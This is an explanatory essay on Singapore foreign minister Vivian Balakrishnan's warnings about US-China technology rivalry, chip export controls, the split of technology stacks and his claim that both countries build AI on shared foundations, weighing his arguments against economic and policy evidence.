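# Vivian Balakrishnan on US-China technology rivalry and the risk of two separate technology stacks

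## Why a small trading state fears a divided technology world

Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister since October 2015, has warned for years that rivalry between the United States and China could divide the world's technology into two systems that do not work together. He expects a split to raise prices, slow science and make conflict more likely, and argues that small trading countries should not have to pick a side. He speaks as a minister, so these are also the positions of Singapore, a city-state that depends on business with both powers.

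Balakrishnan came to the subject from medicine. According to *Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, his official biography from Singapore's Prime Minister's Office, he trained as an eye specialist, served as chief executive of Singapore General Hospital and has been a member of parliament since 2001. From 2014 to 2021 he ran Smart Nation, the government's programme for digital public services. Its products include Singpass, the national digital identity, and PayNow, a payment service.

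In *Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*, delivered to a conference of engineers in May 2026, Balakrishnan (2026) described an AI assistant he had put together to help him prepare for meetings and draft speeches. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer. He took the agent program from a public code library, added other people's tools for memory and speech recognition, connected it to WhatsApp and used Claude, an American language model, for reasoning. He called this "just tool assembly". Such an assistant works only because parts made independently are compatible. In the same speech, he named "superpower contestation" among the things that will complicate the spread of AI.

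### Two kinds of phone

A technology stack is the layers on which a technology rests, with basic science at the bottom, then chips, then software, then the products people buy. Balakrishnan often uses "stack" more loosely, for the whole shared body of science and technology. Bifurcation is the splitting of one shared stack into two that work together poorly or not at all. The split reduces or ends interoperability, the ability of systems from different makers or countries to work together. Decoupling is the deliberate cutting of trade, investment and research ties between two economies. Governments often pursue it through export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or know-how to foreign buyers or require a license for it.

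Mobile phones are an everyday example. The Chinese company Huawei used to sell phones that ran Google's Android. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Within days, Google stopped supplying Android updates and barred Huawei from offering phones with Gmail, Google Maps, YouTube or the Google app store (Fortune, 2019). Huawei released its own system, HarmonyOS, the same year. Early versions borrowed from Android, but by June 2024 the newest version was set to block Android apps (Fortune, 2024). That November Huawei launched what Fortune (2024) described as its first smartphone with a fully homegrown operating system. In November 2026 Huawei announced that recent versions of HarmonyOS ran on more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers, according to *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.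 A bank that wants its app on those devices has to rewrite it for HarmonyOS.

iPhones and Android phones have never run each other's apps, but any developer may write for both, and a chip company may sell to both. When export controls enforce a division, some suppliers are not allowed to sell to both sides, even if they want to. A country that fears being cut off sees a second stack as protection, and the Chinese experts whom Liu and Zhang consulted took HarmonyOS as proof that a company under sanctions can become self-reliant. Singapore cannot build its own stack, so it sees mostly the disadvantages.

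### What Singapore has at stake

"Our trade volume is more than three times our GDP," Balakrishnan told H.R. McMaster, a retired American general and Hoover Institution senior fellow, on *Today's Battlegrounds* in July 2026. Official figures support this. The Economic Survey of Singapore's *Main Indicators of the Singapore Economy* puts GDP in 2025 at S$789.5 billion. *Singapore's Trade*, published by the national statistics department, gives S$1,397.7 billion of trade in goods and S$1,055.3 billion in services, a total of 3.1 times GDP. Trade in goods alone is less than 1.8 times GDP.

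The ratio of trade to GDP compares the full price of everything that crosses the border with the value that people and firms in Singapore add. Re-exports, which are imported goods that are exported again, made up 61.5% of Singapore's goods exports in 2025. A S$100 component that passes through adds S$200 to total trade but perhaps only a few dollars to national income, so a 10% fall in trade would reduce GDP by far less than 30%. The ratio does show how much of the economy consists of serving as a convenient place for goods to pass through, and that business is fragile. Balakrishnan said in New York that even a rise in the risks of trading "erodes the value of hubs like Singapore" (*New Realities for Southeast Asia*, 2018).

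Balakrishnan also argues that Singapore grew rich on good relations with the United States and China at once. In the Hoover interview he credited first the American-led order after 1945, which brought military stability, open markets and multinational companies, and then the "turbocharge" from China's economic opening after 1978. By his account, income per head rose from US$500 to US$90,000 over six decades. He worries that Singapore will go from having "the best of both worlds" to having the worst of both.

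In its simple form, the premise is that the United States is Singapore's main investor and China its main trading partner. The investment half still holds. SingStat's *Latest News & Data* shows that the United States remains the largest source of foreign direct investment in Singapore, and its *Foreign Direct Investment in Singapore 2024* shows that North America accounted for S$875 billion, or 27.9%, of the total stock at the end of 2024. In 2018, Balakrishnan said that China was Singapore's largest trading partner and the United States the fourth. By 2025, Taiwan (S$170.3 billion) had moved ahead of mainland China (S$162.9 billion) in SingStat's figures for goods trade, while the United States was still fourth (S$139.2 billion).

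Singapore also attracts Chinese investment. Caixin Global's *China's Fixed-Asset Investment in Singapore Jumps More Than Eightfold* (2026) reported that China made 20.6% of new fixed-asset investment commitments in 2025, up from 2.5% a year earlier. China overtook the United States, which made 17.3%, for the first time. China's pledges for the year, about S$2.9 billion, are tiny compared with a total investment stock of S$3,130 billion, and the United States could easily regain the lead. If the shift lasts, though, Singapore would lose investment whichever side it was forced to choose.

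Balakrishnan said in July 2026 that Singapore accounts for about 10% of the world's semiconductor supply and about 20% of its chipmaking equipment. Tan See Leng (2025), at the *SEMICON Southeast Asia (SEA) 2025 opening ceremony*, and Alvin Tan (2026), at *SSIA Semiconductor Business Connect 2026*, gave the same figures as one in ten chips and one in five pieces of equipment. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because all three officials speak for the same government and none explains how the figures were calculated. "One in ten chips" seems to count units, which would give a cheap sensor the same weight as an advanced AI processor. The figure supports the claim that Singapore matters to the supply chain, but it does not show that Singapore makes the advanced chips over which Washington and Beijing are fighting.

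The semiconductor industry accounts for 6% of Singapore's GDP and a fifth of its manufacturing output, according to Alvin Tan, and more than 35,000 jobs, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Semiconductor in Singapore*. The board's list of companies with operations there includes the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Micron. A plant in Singapore can therefore have a head office subject to US law and some customers in China. Tan See Leng told the industry in May 2025 that it stood "in the eye of a global trade storm" and that some companies had already put investment decisions on hold.

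### Washington, May 2019

Balakrishnan gave this warning to an American audience on 15 May 2019, in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Much of the speech, *Seeking Opportunities Amidst Disruption* (Balakrishnan, 2019), praised the United States. He called America a "benign hegemon" and said that countries everywhere would want to jump on its technological bandwagon. Then he asked whether the world would "split into two separate bandwagons, on two different journeys", or continue to integrate under rules that all accept. He closed with the "splinternet", an internet broken into separate networks, and said that a world of rival blocs would waste the opportunities of the new technology. Small countries in the middle, he said, "do not wish to be forced into making invidious choices".

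Balakrishnan supported his appeal by arguing that China had gained more than anyone from the American-led order. Its share of the world economy, he said, had tripled from about 5% since it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. He thought China was therefore unlikely to want to wreck that order, though it would want a larger say in the rules, and he considered that legitimate. He also argued that containing China would fail in the long run, because the two powers need to work together on problems such as climate change and pandemics.

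The first step of this argument is the weak one. A country can profit from open markets abroad while keeping its own half closed, and American companies were complaining that China did this. Balakrishnan had listed their grievances himself in New York the year before: limited access to the Chinese market, restricted investment and quarrels over intellectual property. A country's past gains from open markets are also a poor guide to what it will do once it expects others to cut it off.

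On the day of the Washington speech, the US Commerce Department announced that it would add Huawei to its Entity List, according to International Trade Insights' *Huawei Targeted by Entity List Designation and Executive Order* (2019). The listing, which cut off Huawei's supply of Android, took effect the next day. It also covered 68 affiliates outside the United States, in 26 places including Singapore, according to Thompson Hine's *Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd. and 68 Affiliates Added to BIS Entity List* (2019). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) gave the grounds as activities contrary to national security or foreign policy, including alleged financial services to Iran in breach of US sanctions, and obstruction of justice. Officials would review licence applications under a "presumption of denial", with a 90-day exemption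 to keep existing phones and networks running.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs the list, requires a licence for the "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of any controlled item to a listed company. A Singaporean trader therefore needs Washington's permission to ship a controlled American component to a Huawei unit in Brazil, or to sell it to Huawei's listed affiliate in Singapore. Re-exports make up most of Singapore's goods exports, so the choice Balakrishnan hoped to avoid can arise whenever a shipment needs a licence.

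Balakrishnan did not mention Huawei in his prepared remarks, and the fact that he spoke on the day of its listing does not show that he was responding to it. He had already told an audience in New York in September 2018 that having to make "invidious choices" would be a "nightmare". American officials could fairly reply that refusing to supply a company they suspect of breaking sanctions does not mean they want two technology worlds. But the phone market still split, and a country that depends on the shared system bears the consequences whatever the motive was.

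Six weeks later, at the *Smart Nation Innovations Week Gala Dinner 2019*, Balakrishnan (2019) said that engineers make new products by endlessly recombining "components that are shared and interoperable", so a splinternet would have a profound impact on science and business. He was blunt about Singapore's influence over the outcome, saying, "We have skin in the game but we do not have a say."

### Overlapping circles of friends

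In 2019 Balakrishnan had presented a divided technology world mainly as a missed opportunity, but by late 2022 he was describing it as part of a spiral that could end in fighting. On 1 November 2022, weeks after the United States imposed broad controls on chip sales to China, he addressed a conference on ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. In the speech, *Keynote Address at the 37th ASEAN Roundtable*, Balakrishnan (2022) traced the trouble between the two powers to a lack of "strategic trust", meaning each one's confidence that the other does not intend it harm. Without that trust, each side assumes the worst as a precaution and acts accordingly, and the other reacts. He compared this with 1914, when a chain of reactions produced a war that nobody had set out to start. He said that technological bifurcation and the splitting of supply chains were already under way.

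Balakrishnan would prefer the United States and China to have "overlapping circles of friends", with each country in the region keeping its own mix of ties to both powers and no line separating an American camp from a Chinese one. He contrasted this with Europe, where the Iron Curtain fell but the question of where the dividing line runs "did not go away". He suggested, "at the risk of gross oversimplification", that the war in Ukraine was an instance of that question. Asia, he said, had had enough of proxy wars and wanted no such lines. He said Singapore therefore tells both powers, "do not make us choose. We will refuse to choose."

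Singapore has ties to both the United States and China, but it is not equally close to both. In Washington in 2019, Balakrishnan said that American forces were the most frequent foreign visitors to Singapore's military facilities and that Singapore's air force kept three training detachments in the United States. He added that Chinese and Russian ships also stop in Singapore, but he described no comparable military ties with either country.

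The European example can also be used against Balakrishnan's argument. Russia invaded Ukraine, which stood between the camps and outside NATO, but has not invaded any NATO member. This could suggest that a small state is safer with a firm ally than in an unclear position between the camps. Technology raises a separate problem for a state that wants to stay in both circles. A government can sign partnership agreements with Washington and Beijing in the same year at little cost. But if their technology systems stop working together, it has to pay for two of everything, and rules like the Huawei listing make some combinations illegal.

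Balakrishnan refuses to choose sides but still speaks out. He called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a direct assault on the UN Charter and on the territorial integrity and sovereign equality of states, and said that Singapore had to respond: "Not take a side, but take a stand". Taking a stand here means applying a principle to any offender, rather than backing one power because of who it is. He told McMaster in 2026 that Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to impose sanctions. He also said that he still meets the Russian foreign minister regularly and had been in Russia a month earlier, and that Singapore has also said no to America and China.

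The difference may be hard to see from Moscow, since sanctions have much the same effect whatever the reason for them. McMaster argued that the real choice is "between sovereignty and servitude", which would make siding with America a matter of principle too. Balakrishnan answered that America should stay engaged in the region without demanding "exclusive allegiance or servitude".

The distinction works best where there is a clear rule. The UN Charter forbids invasion, and a state as small as Singapore has good reason to defend that rule. No comparable text settles whose chips a data centre should use or which country's AI standards to adopt, so Singapore has to decide each technology question according to its own interests. Balakrishnan himself qualified the policy, telling McMaster that Singapore will refuse to choose sides "for as long as we can do so".

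## The 2022 chip controls and his case against splitting the stack

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out the rules, which required licences for the most powerful computing chips and for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. The rules also covered certain products made outside the United States.

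A second set of limits applied to chip factories in China. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any factory making logic chips, which do the calculating, at the 14 or 16 nanometre generation or newer. Similar thresholds applied to memory chips. Officials would refuse licences by default for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for factories owned by foreign multinationals. Americans could no longer help any of these factories without a licence.

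The bureau justified the controls by saying that China used these chips to produce advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and been content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Commerce officials tied the new controls to that goal at a public briefing on 13 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

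The two reasons lead to different policies. Keeping chips out of weapons programmes has a natural limit, because most chips are never used in weapons, but seeking a lead "as large as possible" has none. Under the sliding scale, China could buy better chips as American ones improved, but a threshold fixed at 14 nanometres shuts it out of more of the market with each new generation.

### From mistrust to a split

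Balakrishnan gave his fullest answer on 9 November 2022, to bankers, economists and investors at the Next Step Global Conference in Singapore. According to the ministry's *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Remarks* (Balakrishnan, 2022), he began, as he had a week earlier, with "an almost complete lack of strategic trust". He blamed this partly on a Western hope that open markets would make China's politics more Western, and partly on American alarm at meeting a true peer competitor for the first time.

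He then described how each side responds to its fears. He quoted Sullivan's line about the lead and called the chip controls "all but a declaration of a technology war". He said that China also treats technological self-sufficiency as "a matter of existential importance", and that its leaders denounce decoupling while making their own supply chains more secure. Both may come to see their dependence on each other as a liability and reduce it.

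Fear of a split into two technology stacks can produce one, even if neither side wants it. An American official worried about Chinese missiles restricts chips. A Chinese official worried about the next restriction then funds a domestic substitute, and the American takes that spending as evidence of a bid for dominance.

Bloomberg's *Singapore wants open supply chains as US levels China chip curbs* words Balakrishnan's speech slightly differently, giving "all but a technology war" without the word "declaration". It also quotes him calling for a network that allows "co-existence and collaboration between competing technological stacks". The ministry's transcript doesn't include that sentence, but in it he does speak of "the technological and economic stacks of both superpowers" and says the overlap between them will depend on Washington and Beijing. In both versions, he already treated the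 stack as partly split and was arguing about how much of it would stay shared.

His account may overstate how similar the two powers are. In the same speech he said China's pursuit of self-reliance was "not a new phenomenon" and mentioned Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that predates the controls by years. If Beijing meant to build its own chip industry anyway, American restraint would at most have delayed the split.

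Vertinsky, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *The political economy and dynamics of bifurcated world governance*, are closer to Balakrishnan on motives, since they judge China's drive for self-reliance to be largely defensive. But they think a near-complete split is unlikely, because the cost would be prohibitive for both countries, and American multinationals and allies would resist it. They also expected tighter central control to weaken Chinese innovation, which would calm Washington. That weakening has not happened in AI. Garekar (2026), in *What the West misses when it judges China's dogged AI pursuit*, credits China's cheap and efficient models to state subsidies and fierce domestic competition.

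### Three costs

Balakrishnan was arguing against a split before the controls. In January 2020 he told teachers that science advances by "discoveries upon discoveries", and that a real split would mean "if you use Chinese technology, you cannot use American technology" (Balakrishnan, 2020, *Staying Together In A Turbulent World*). In Geneva, a week after the controls, he predicted that a split would bring slower progress, higher costs and a greater risk of conflict (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Participation at GESDA Summit*).

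He explained these costs most clearly in Canberra on 1 May 2023, in a speech the ministry published as *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Keynote Address* (Balakrishnan, 2023). He said prices rise because companies choose suppliers "just in case" rather than for efficiency. Progress slows because competing camps work on "different and likely, possibly, incompatible systems of technology". Countries that depend less on each other are also less inhibited about confrontation. The news site InnovationAus shortened his description of the technology to "possibly incompatible systems", which omits his hesitation between "likely" and "possibly". That hesitation is informative because much of the cost depends on how incompatible the systems become.

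On 16 July 2025 he repeated all three at the Aspen Security Forum in Colorado. The transcript, published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Working Visit by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan to Aspen* (2025), contains his bluntest version of the third, that after a split, rivals "have less to lose from just chucking the whole kitchen sink" at each other.

### Higher prices

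In an invented example, a piece of software costs 100 to develop and 1 to supply to each of 100 users, so the average cost per user is 100/100 + 1 = 2. If the users split into two groups of 50, each with its own version that costs 100 to develop, the average rises by 50% to 100/50 + 1 = 3. If the two sides can still share 60 of the development cost and duplicate only the other 40, the average is 60/100 + 40/50 + 1 = 2.4. A small country whose banks and phone companies have to run both separate versions pays 3 for each, or 6 in total instead of 2.

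That increase happens once, so inflation, the rate at which prices rise, jumps during the split and then falls back, leaving prices higher. In 2022 Balakrishnan spoke of "built-in higher inflation", which would be right only if new divisions kept adding costs every year. By November 2025, in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Remarks at the Opening Panel* (Balakrishnan, 2025), he was predicting "some inflation" and a "bout" of it, which is more accurate.

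The example also leaves out competition. A sole supplier can charge far more than its costs, and a second one may force the price down even though the world now pays for development twice. The cheap Chinese models that Garekar describes are one such benefit. But customers gain only if they can switch. If the law or incompatible equipment ties each buyer to one stack, each supplier has a monopoly over its own customers.

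Some of the extra cost also pays for protection against supply disruptions. In Canberra, Balakrishnan called this "paying a premium for resilience", and after the pandemic's shortages many governments think it is worth paying. But he had argued in 2022 that a split makes supply less resilient because it concentrates risk. A split gives a spare supplier to countries that are free to use both stacks, but leaves those confined to one with fewer suppliers than before.

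Estimates of the economic losses from a divided world vary widely. In *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023), an International Monetary Fund staff paper, Aiyar and colleagues estimate the loss from divided trade at 0.2% to 7% of world output. The low figure assumes limited barriers and easy adjustment, while the high one assumes a severe break and costly adjustment for firms. Adding technological decoupling raised the losses to between 8% and 12% in some countries.

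*The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers 2022), a World Trade Organization working paper, helps to explain the range of estimates. In ordinary trade models the losses are modest, because buyers find other suppliers. In this paper's model, producers also learn from the parts they import. When the world is divided into an eastern and a western bloc, trade and learning between the blocs both stop, and losses reach 12% in some regions, with poorer regions hit hardest. The largest estimates therefore depend more on Balakrishnan's second cost, slower progress, than on his first. They also assume a far wider break than the 2022 controls, which covered a narrow band of products.

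Vertinsky and colleagues report that China supplied 51% of American computer imports in 2019 and that exports to China supported about 758,000 American jobs. These figures measure the trade and jobs exposed to a break. The losses are less certain because some of the orders and jobs would move elsewhere.

### Slower progress

Balakrishnan argues that splitting the stack would duplicate scientific work and that passports would limit which scientists could work together. In November 2022, he said the whole world had worked on one stack since the Renaissance, and that this was why chips had become cheaper and more powerful. In Aspen, he also pointed to patents, which give an inventor a temporary monopoly for publishing a discovery and then let everyone else build on it.

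Balakrishnan makes the past sound more open than it was. Governments have always kept military research they fund secret, and the Soviet Union developed much of its technology in isolation. His point holds better for civilian technology and for the last four decades.

The stronger objection is that rivals work harder. A government that fears falling behind funds research it would otherwise have skipped, and two teams that cannot copy each other may try different methods and find a better one. Balakrishnan himself gave some evidence for this when he told the Aspen audience that "the trade tensions just turbocharges their efforts at self-reliance", meaning China's efforts. He was talking about trade tensions in general rather than the chip controls in particular, but a shortage of foreign chips would give Chinese firms the same motive.

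However, much of the effort behind self-reliance goes into rebuilding things that already exist, as Huawei did when it replaced Android. This can be a great achievement for the company but add little to what the world knows how to do. Rivalry speeds up science as a whole only when the extra money and variety of methods outweigh the duplicated work and lost exchange of ideas.

Nobody has measured that balance for chips or AI. AI has advanced very quickly since 2022, so the most extreme version of the warning, that controls would halt progress, is wrong. But progress might still have been faster with open trade. Balakrishnan returned to the point in July 2026 and spoke of "a significant penalty to the speed of progress", a claim that is compatible with fast progress but very hard to test. He added that a divided world will find it harder to agree on how to handle the technology's dangers, a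 concern that does not depend on the speed of progress.

### Greater danger of conflict

The third cost rests on the idea that countries hold back from a fight when they have a lot to lose. The outbreak of war in 1914 is a problem for this idea, because Britain and Germany were major trading partners. Balakrishnan himself had invoked 1914 a week before the November 2022 speech, and he returned to the First World War a year later, in remarks quoted in Bloomberg's *Singapore Sees 'Moment of Danger' as Wars, Tensions Divide World* (2023). The Wire China's *Sleepwalking Toward Accidental Conflict* (2023) points out that people in 1914 also argued that a globalised world had too much at stake to break up.

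Trade can even worsen a rivalry. An essay from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, *Small states are the best bet for keeping world at peace*, gives the example of the "China shock", in which trade with China benefited the United States overall but displaced workers in some industries. Their anger strengthened the nationalism that is now separating the two economies.

The Cold War also complicates his argument, because the American and Soviet blocs had largely separate technology and traded little, yet the two superpowers never fought each other directly. Nuclear weapons probably had more to do with that than trade policy did. The precedent should still give Southeast Asians little comfort, since the superpowers fought proxy wars in their region.

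These examples are still consistent with a weaker claim, that mutual dependence makes a fight more damaging without ruling it out. Events in 2025 give that claim some support. In November, Balakrishnan said that Washington and Beijing had each identified "pain points" and settled for a "tactical pause", though he expected at least partial decoupling to continue. The United States could restrict China's supply of chips, and China could restrict America's supply of critical minerals. Neither would have had the same reason to pause if it had needed nothing from the other. But Balakrishnan conceded that this dependence had also given each country a way to hurt the other: "Interdependency used to be a good thing; now it is a vulnerability."

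### The security case for controls

None of the three losses Balakrishnan lists rebuts the American argument. If China would have used the chips to build better weapons, higher prices and slower research may be worth accepting in order to face a weaker opponent. He described this concern fairly in his November 2022 speech, but his list leaves out whatever military advantage the controls preserve, which a full account would include.

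American officials could add that they did not try to split the whole stack. The rules left older chips largely alone and allowed for exceptions at foreign-owned factories. On this view, the controls restrict only the most dangerous part of the technology and let ordinary trade continue. The weakness of this argument is that Sullivan's stated goal gives Beijing no assurance about how far the controls will extend. He had also praised the sanctions on Russia as proof that export controls could become "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries (Sullivan).

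Much then depends on how long the advantage lasts. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote that American policy had for decades treated China as a copycat, "ultimately dependent on access to Western technology". Controls work best against a country like that. If China can build its own replacements, the controls may delay it by a few years and leave the United States with less leverage over it. But even with a "turbocharged" effort, Chinese chipmakers may remain behind without the best machines, and the controls would then be doing what Washington wanted. Balakrishnan's remark is evidence of Chinese motivation, not of the results on which the argument depends.

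### A non-aligned movement for technology

Balakrishnan wanted the two powers to reach a modus vivendi, a workable way to coexist. In case they did not, he raised the idea of a new Non-Aligned Movement for other countries, asking in November 2022 what one would look like for "science, technology, and supply chains". Many countries that wanted to join neither bloc had formed the original movement during the Cold War.

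He said it would be multipolar, open and based on rules, and its members would commit to open science and to "the fair sharing and harvesting of intellectual property". They would compete to be innovative and trustworthy, and nobody would judge them by which side they had taken. The proposal applied his idea of overlapping circles of friends to research and manufacturing.

He said twice that these were "early days". He did not say who would join it, who would pay, who would settle disputes, or whether the United States and China could be members. The two countries are quarrelling over "fair sharing" of intellectual property, among other things, so the phrase alone does not resolve their dispute.

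The proposal also faces an obstacle that the original movement did not. A government could stay out of both Cold War alliances by declining to sign a treaty, but a technology network needs chips and machines, and the 2022 rules cover certain products even when a company outside the United States makes them. Members that rely on such products cannot promise to share them freely with everyone unless Washington gives permission. Otherwise they would have to build their own substitutes, which would mean a third stack, with all the costs in the example above.

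No organisation by that name came of it. In Canberra six months later, Balakrishnan talked about trade pacts and digital economy agreements and did not mention a non-aligned movement. He hoped a planned digital economy agreement among Southeast Asian countries would make their systems more interoperable with Australia's. In November 2025 he called for a "coalition of the willing" to keep globalisation going, with a partnership between the European Union and the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries (Balakrishnan). This proposal keeps the spirit of the original, but it is about trade and does little for open science.

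In October 2026 he returned to technology with a different plan, which called for governments, technology companies and the wider international community to agree on common norms and guardrails, according to CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026). Chee (2026), in *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*, reports that he wanted small and developing countries to help shape those norms and guardrails. The 2022 proposal had offered countries a way to keep working together if the two powers split, whereas the newer one depends on bringing the most powerful governments and companies into the same agreement.

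## His claim that America and China build AI on the same foundations

Balakrishnan says that American and Chinese laboratories build their AI systems on the same science, and that forcing them apart would slow the technology and make its dangers harder to handle. He speaks of a single AI stack, whereas in November 2022 he described two stacks for chips, one for each superpower.

He made an early version of the claim on 21 September 2023, speaking by video to the Global Emerging Technology Summit. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union had "two separate technological and even intellectual ecosystems", while America and China compete "within the same intellectual ecosystem", according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Fireside Chat* (2023). In July 2026 he told McMaster that AI developers have large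 language models in common, along with the transformers underneath them and the methods for pretraining, reinforcement learning and later refinement.

### What the two countries share

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Most of these models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. It calculates how much each word in a passage should affect the interpretation of the others, so that "bank" has a different meaning near "river" than near "loan".

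In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct next word more likely. If the text reads "the capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 40%, the adjustment raises that probability. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring system marks the results, and the algorithm makes successful approaches more likely.

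All of these are ideas, and once published they spread easily between countries. A Chinese laboratory can use the mathematics without an American supplier, but it does need chips.

Balakrishnan went further on 25 September 2026, in a conversation at the Asia Society in New York with its president, the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd. "The mathematicians, the techniques, the machines are the same," he said, as Garekar reported. He also credited AI's rapid progress to a common stack that was open and competitive. His claim is well supported for the techniques, but less so for the machines after four years of chip controls.

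### The Soviet contrast

The comparison with the Soviet Union is hard to reconcile with his account of the stack's history. In 2022 and 2025 he said the world had worked on one stack for centuries. At the 2023 summit he credited a single global stack with the progress and peace of "the last seven decades", a period that includes most of the Cold War. Moments later he said the Soviet Union had used a separate stack.

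These statements can all be roughly true if "stack" has two meanings. One is scientific knowledge, which has been largely common for centuries, and Soviet and American physicists used the same equations. The other is the technology built on that knowledge, with its factories and markets, and this is where the Soviet Union had a separate system. The single stack of the last seven decades would then be the American-led one, which the Soviet bloc stayed outside and China joined after 1978. Balakrishnan came close to saying this when he told McMaster that China had "benefited from the American operating system". His phrase "even intellectual ecosystems" doesn't fit this reading and is probably an exaggeration. Even in technology the separation was incomplete, since from the early 1970s the Soviet bloc produced mainframe computers modelled on IBM's.

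This reading is a problem for his claim, because if two powers could share physics and still build separate technology, shared mathematics alone will not keep the American and Chinese AI industries from separating.

He also told McMaster that the Soviet system collapsed because it couldn't compete with America. A separate Chinese stack wouldn't necessarily fail too, because China starts from a much stronger position. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 comparison of the two sides, the research firm Rhodium Group judges that China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole stack. America's strength depends on partners such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands.

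### Chips, tools and data centres

The economist Alicia García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that AI can split at some layers and not at others. A split can last where one government, or a few acting together, controls the supply. Advanced chips, the machines that print them and the fast memory used with them come from a handful of companies, and officials can count and stop shipments. A model is a file that people can copy, so she expects software to keep crossing between the two sides while hardware divides.

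The evidence on chips mostly supports her. Since 2020 Chinese firms have gradually lost access to the foreign factories that make advanced AI chips. Huawei and SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, can make 7-nanometre chips, but Rhodium Group calculates that TSMC of Taiwan alone has more than 11 times as much capacity at newer generations. Huawei's flagship AI server system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's to do the same computing. By 2030 China could have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, but with Huawei's hardware they would provide only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped centres.

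Different chips also need different software, so developers have to adapt code written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on Huawei's. Lang, Duranton and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Great Divide*, a Boston Consulting Group article, that the two countries' stacks are "increasingly incompatible" because each country is trying to depend less on the other. This doesn't contradict Balakrishnan's point about techniques, because engineers can use the same training method on both kinds of chip.

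The two countries still share suppliers of chipmaking tools, though less each year. Foreign companies hold about three quarters of the Chinese market, according to Rhodium Group. But between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell 3% a year, while those of China's top five grew 36% a year. If those rates continued and applied to the whole market, Chinese suppliers would hold half of it in a little over three years. They might still lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, makes tools for nearly every step except lithography.

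American AI firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Chinese developers partly make up for this by renting servers abroad, which American rules still allow in some cases, and by smuggling chips. Some of them are therefore using the same machines as their American rivals, as Balakrishnan said, but the American government is considering rules to stop the rentals.

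America also depends on China. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials, and it refines nearly all the rare earths used in high-performance magnets, which chipmaking machines need. His image of conjoined twins fits the hardware layer well, because neither country can yet build the hardware without materials or tools from the other's side.

The American case for controlling chips gets stronger, however, the more the two sides share their methods. If everyone knows how to train a model, the advantage goes to whoever can train the largest one and run the most experiments. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all stem from its shortage of computing power. American officials could therefore accept what Balakrishnan says about transformers and still draw the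 opposite conclusion about export controls.

### Models that cross the border

The two countries' finished models are close in capability. Balakrishnan put the American lead at perhaps six months, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). Rhodium Group estimates that the lead has ranged from three to fourteen months since 2023, based on an index that combines more than 50 tests. Every model that advanced the frontier in that period was American.

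Chinese developers have nevertheless spread their models widely by making them open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own computers. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in 2025 and American ones for 31%. Automated systems may download the same model many times, so the figures don't show how many people use them. A better sign of shared foundations is the more than 180,000 models that other developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

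American companies also use Chinese models. Rhodium Group reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, partly by sending its engineers' routine requests to Chinese models by default. Other companies do the same, keeping expensive American models for complex work, and can cut the cost of running AI by up to 90%. Rhodium Group considers wide use of Chinese models a security risk and a threat to American influence over AI standards, and thinks Washington may respond. The government could discourage users with sanctions or trade blacklistings, short of a blanket ban, and could fund competing American open-weight models.

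American companies' use of these models partly supports García-Herrero's view that software is porous. Washington cannot recall a downloaded file, but it can make using it legally risky. The supply from China could also shrink, because open-weight models earn their makers little, some Chinese developers have adopted stricter licences, and Rhodium Group thinks Beijing may grow less willing to see the most capable models released. Models already downloaded would keep working but fall behind newer ones.

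Developers also transfer abilities between models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese laboratories have distilled American models, often against the wishes of the companies that made them. Some of the common stack therefore comes from copying that one side is trying to stop, rather than from the open exchange Balakrishnan praises.

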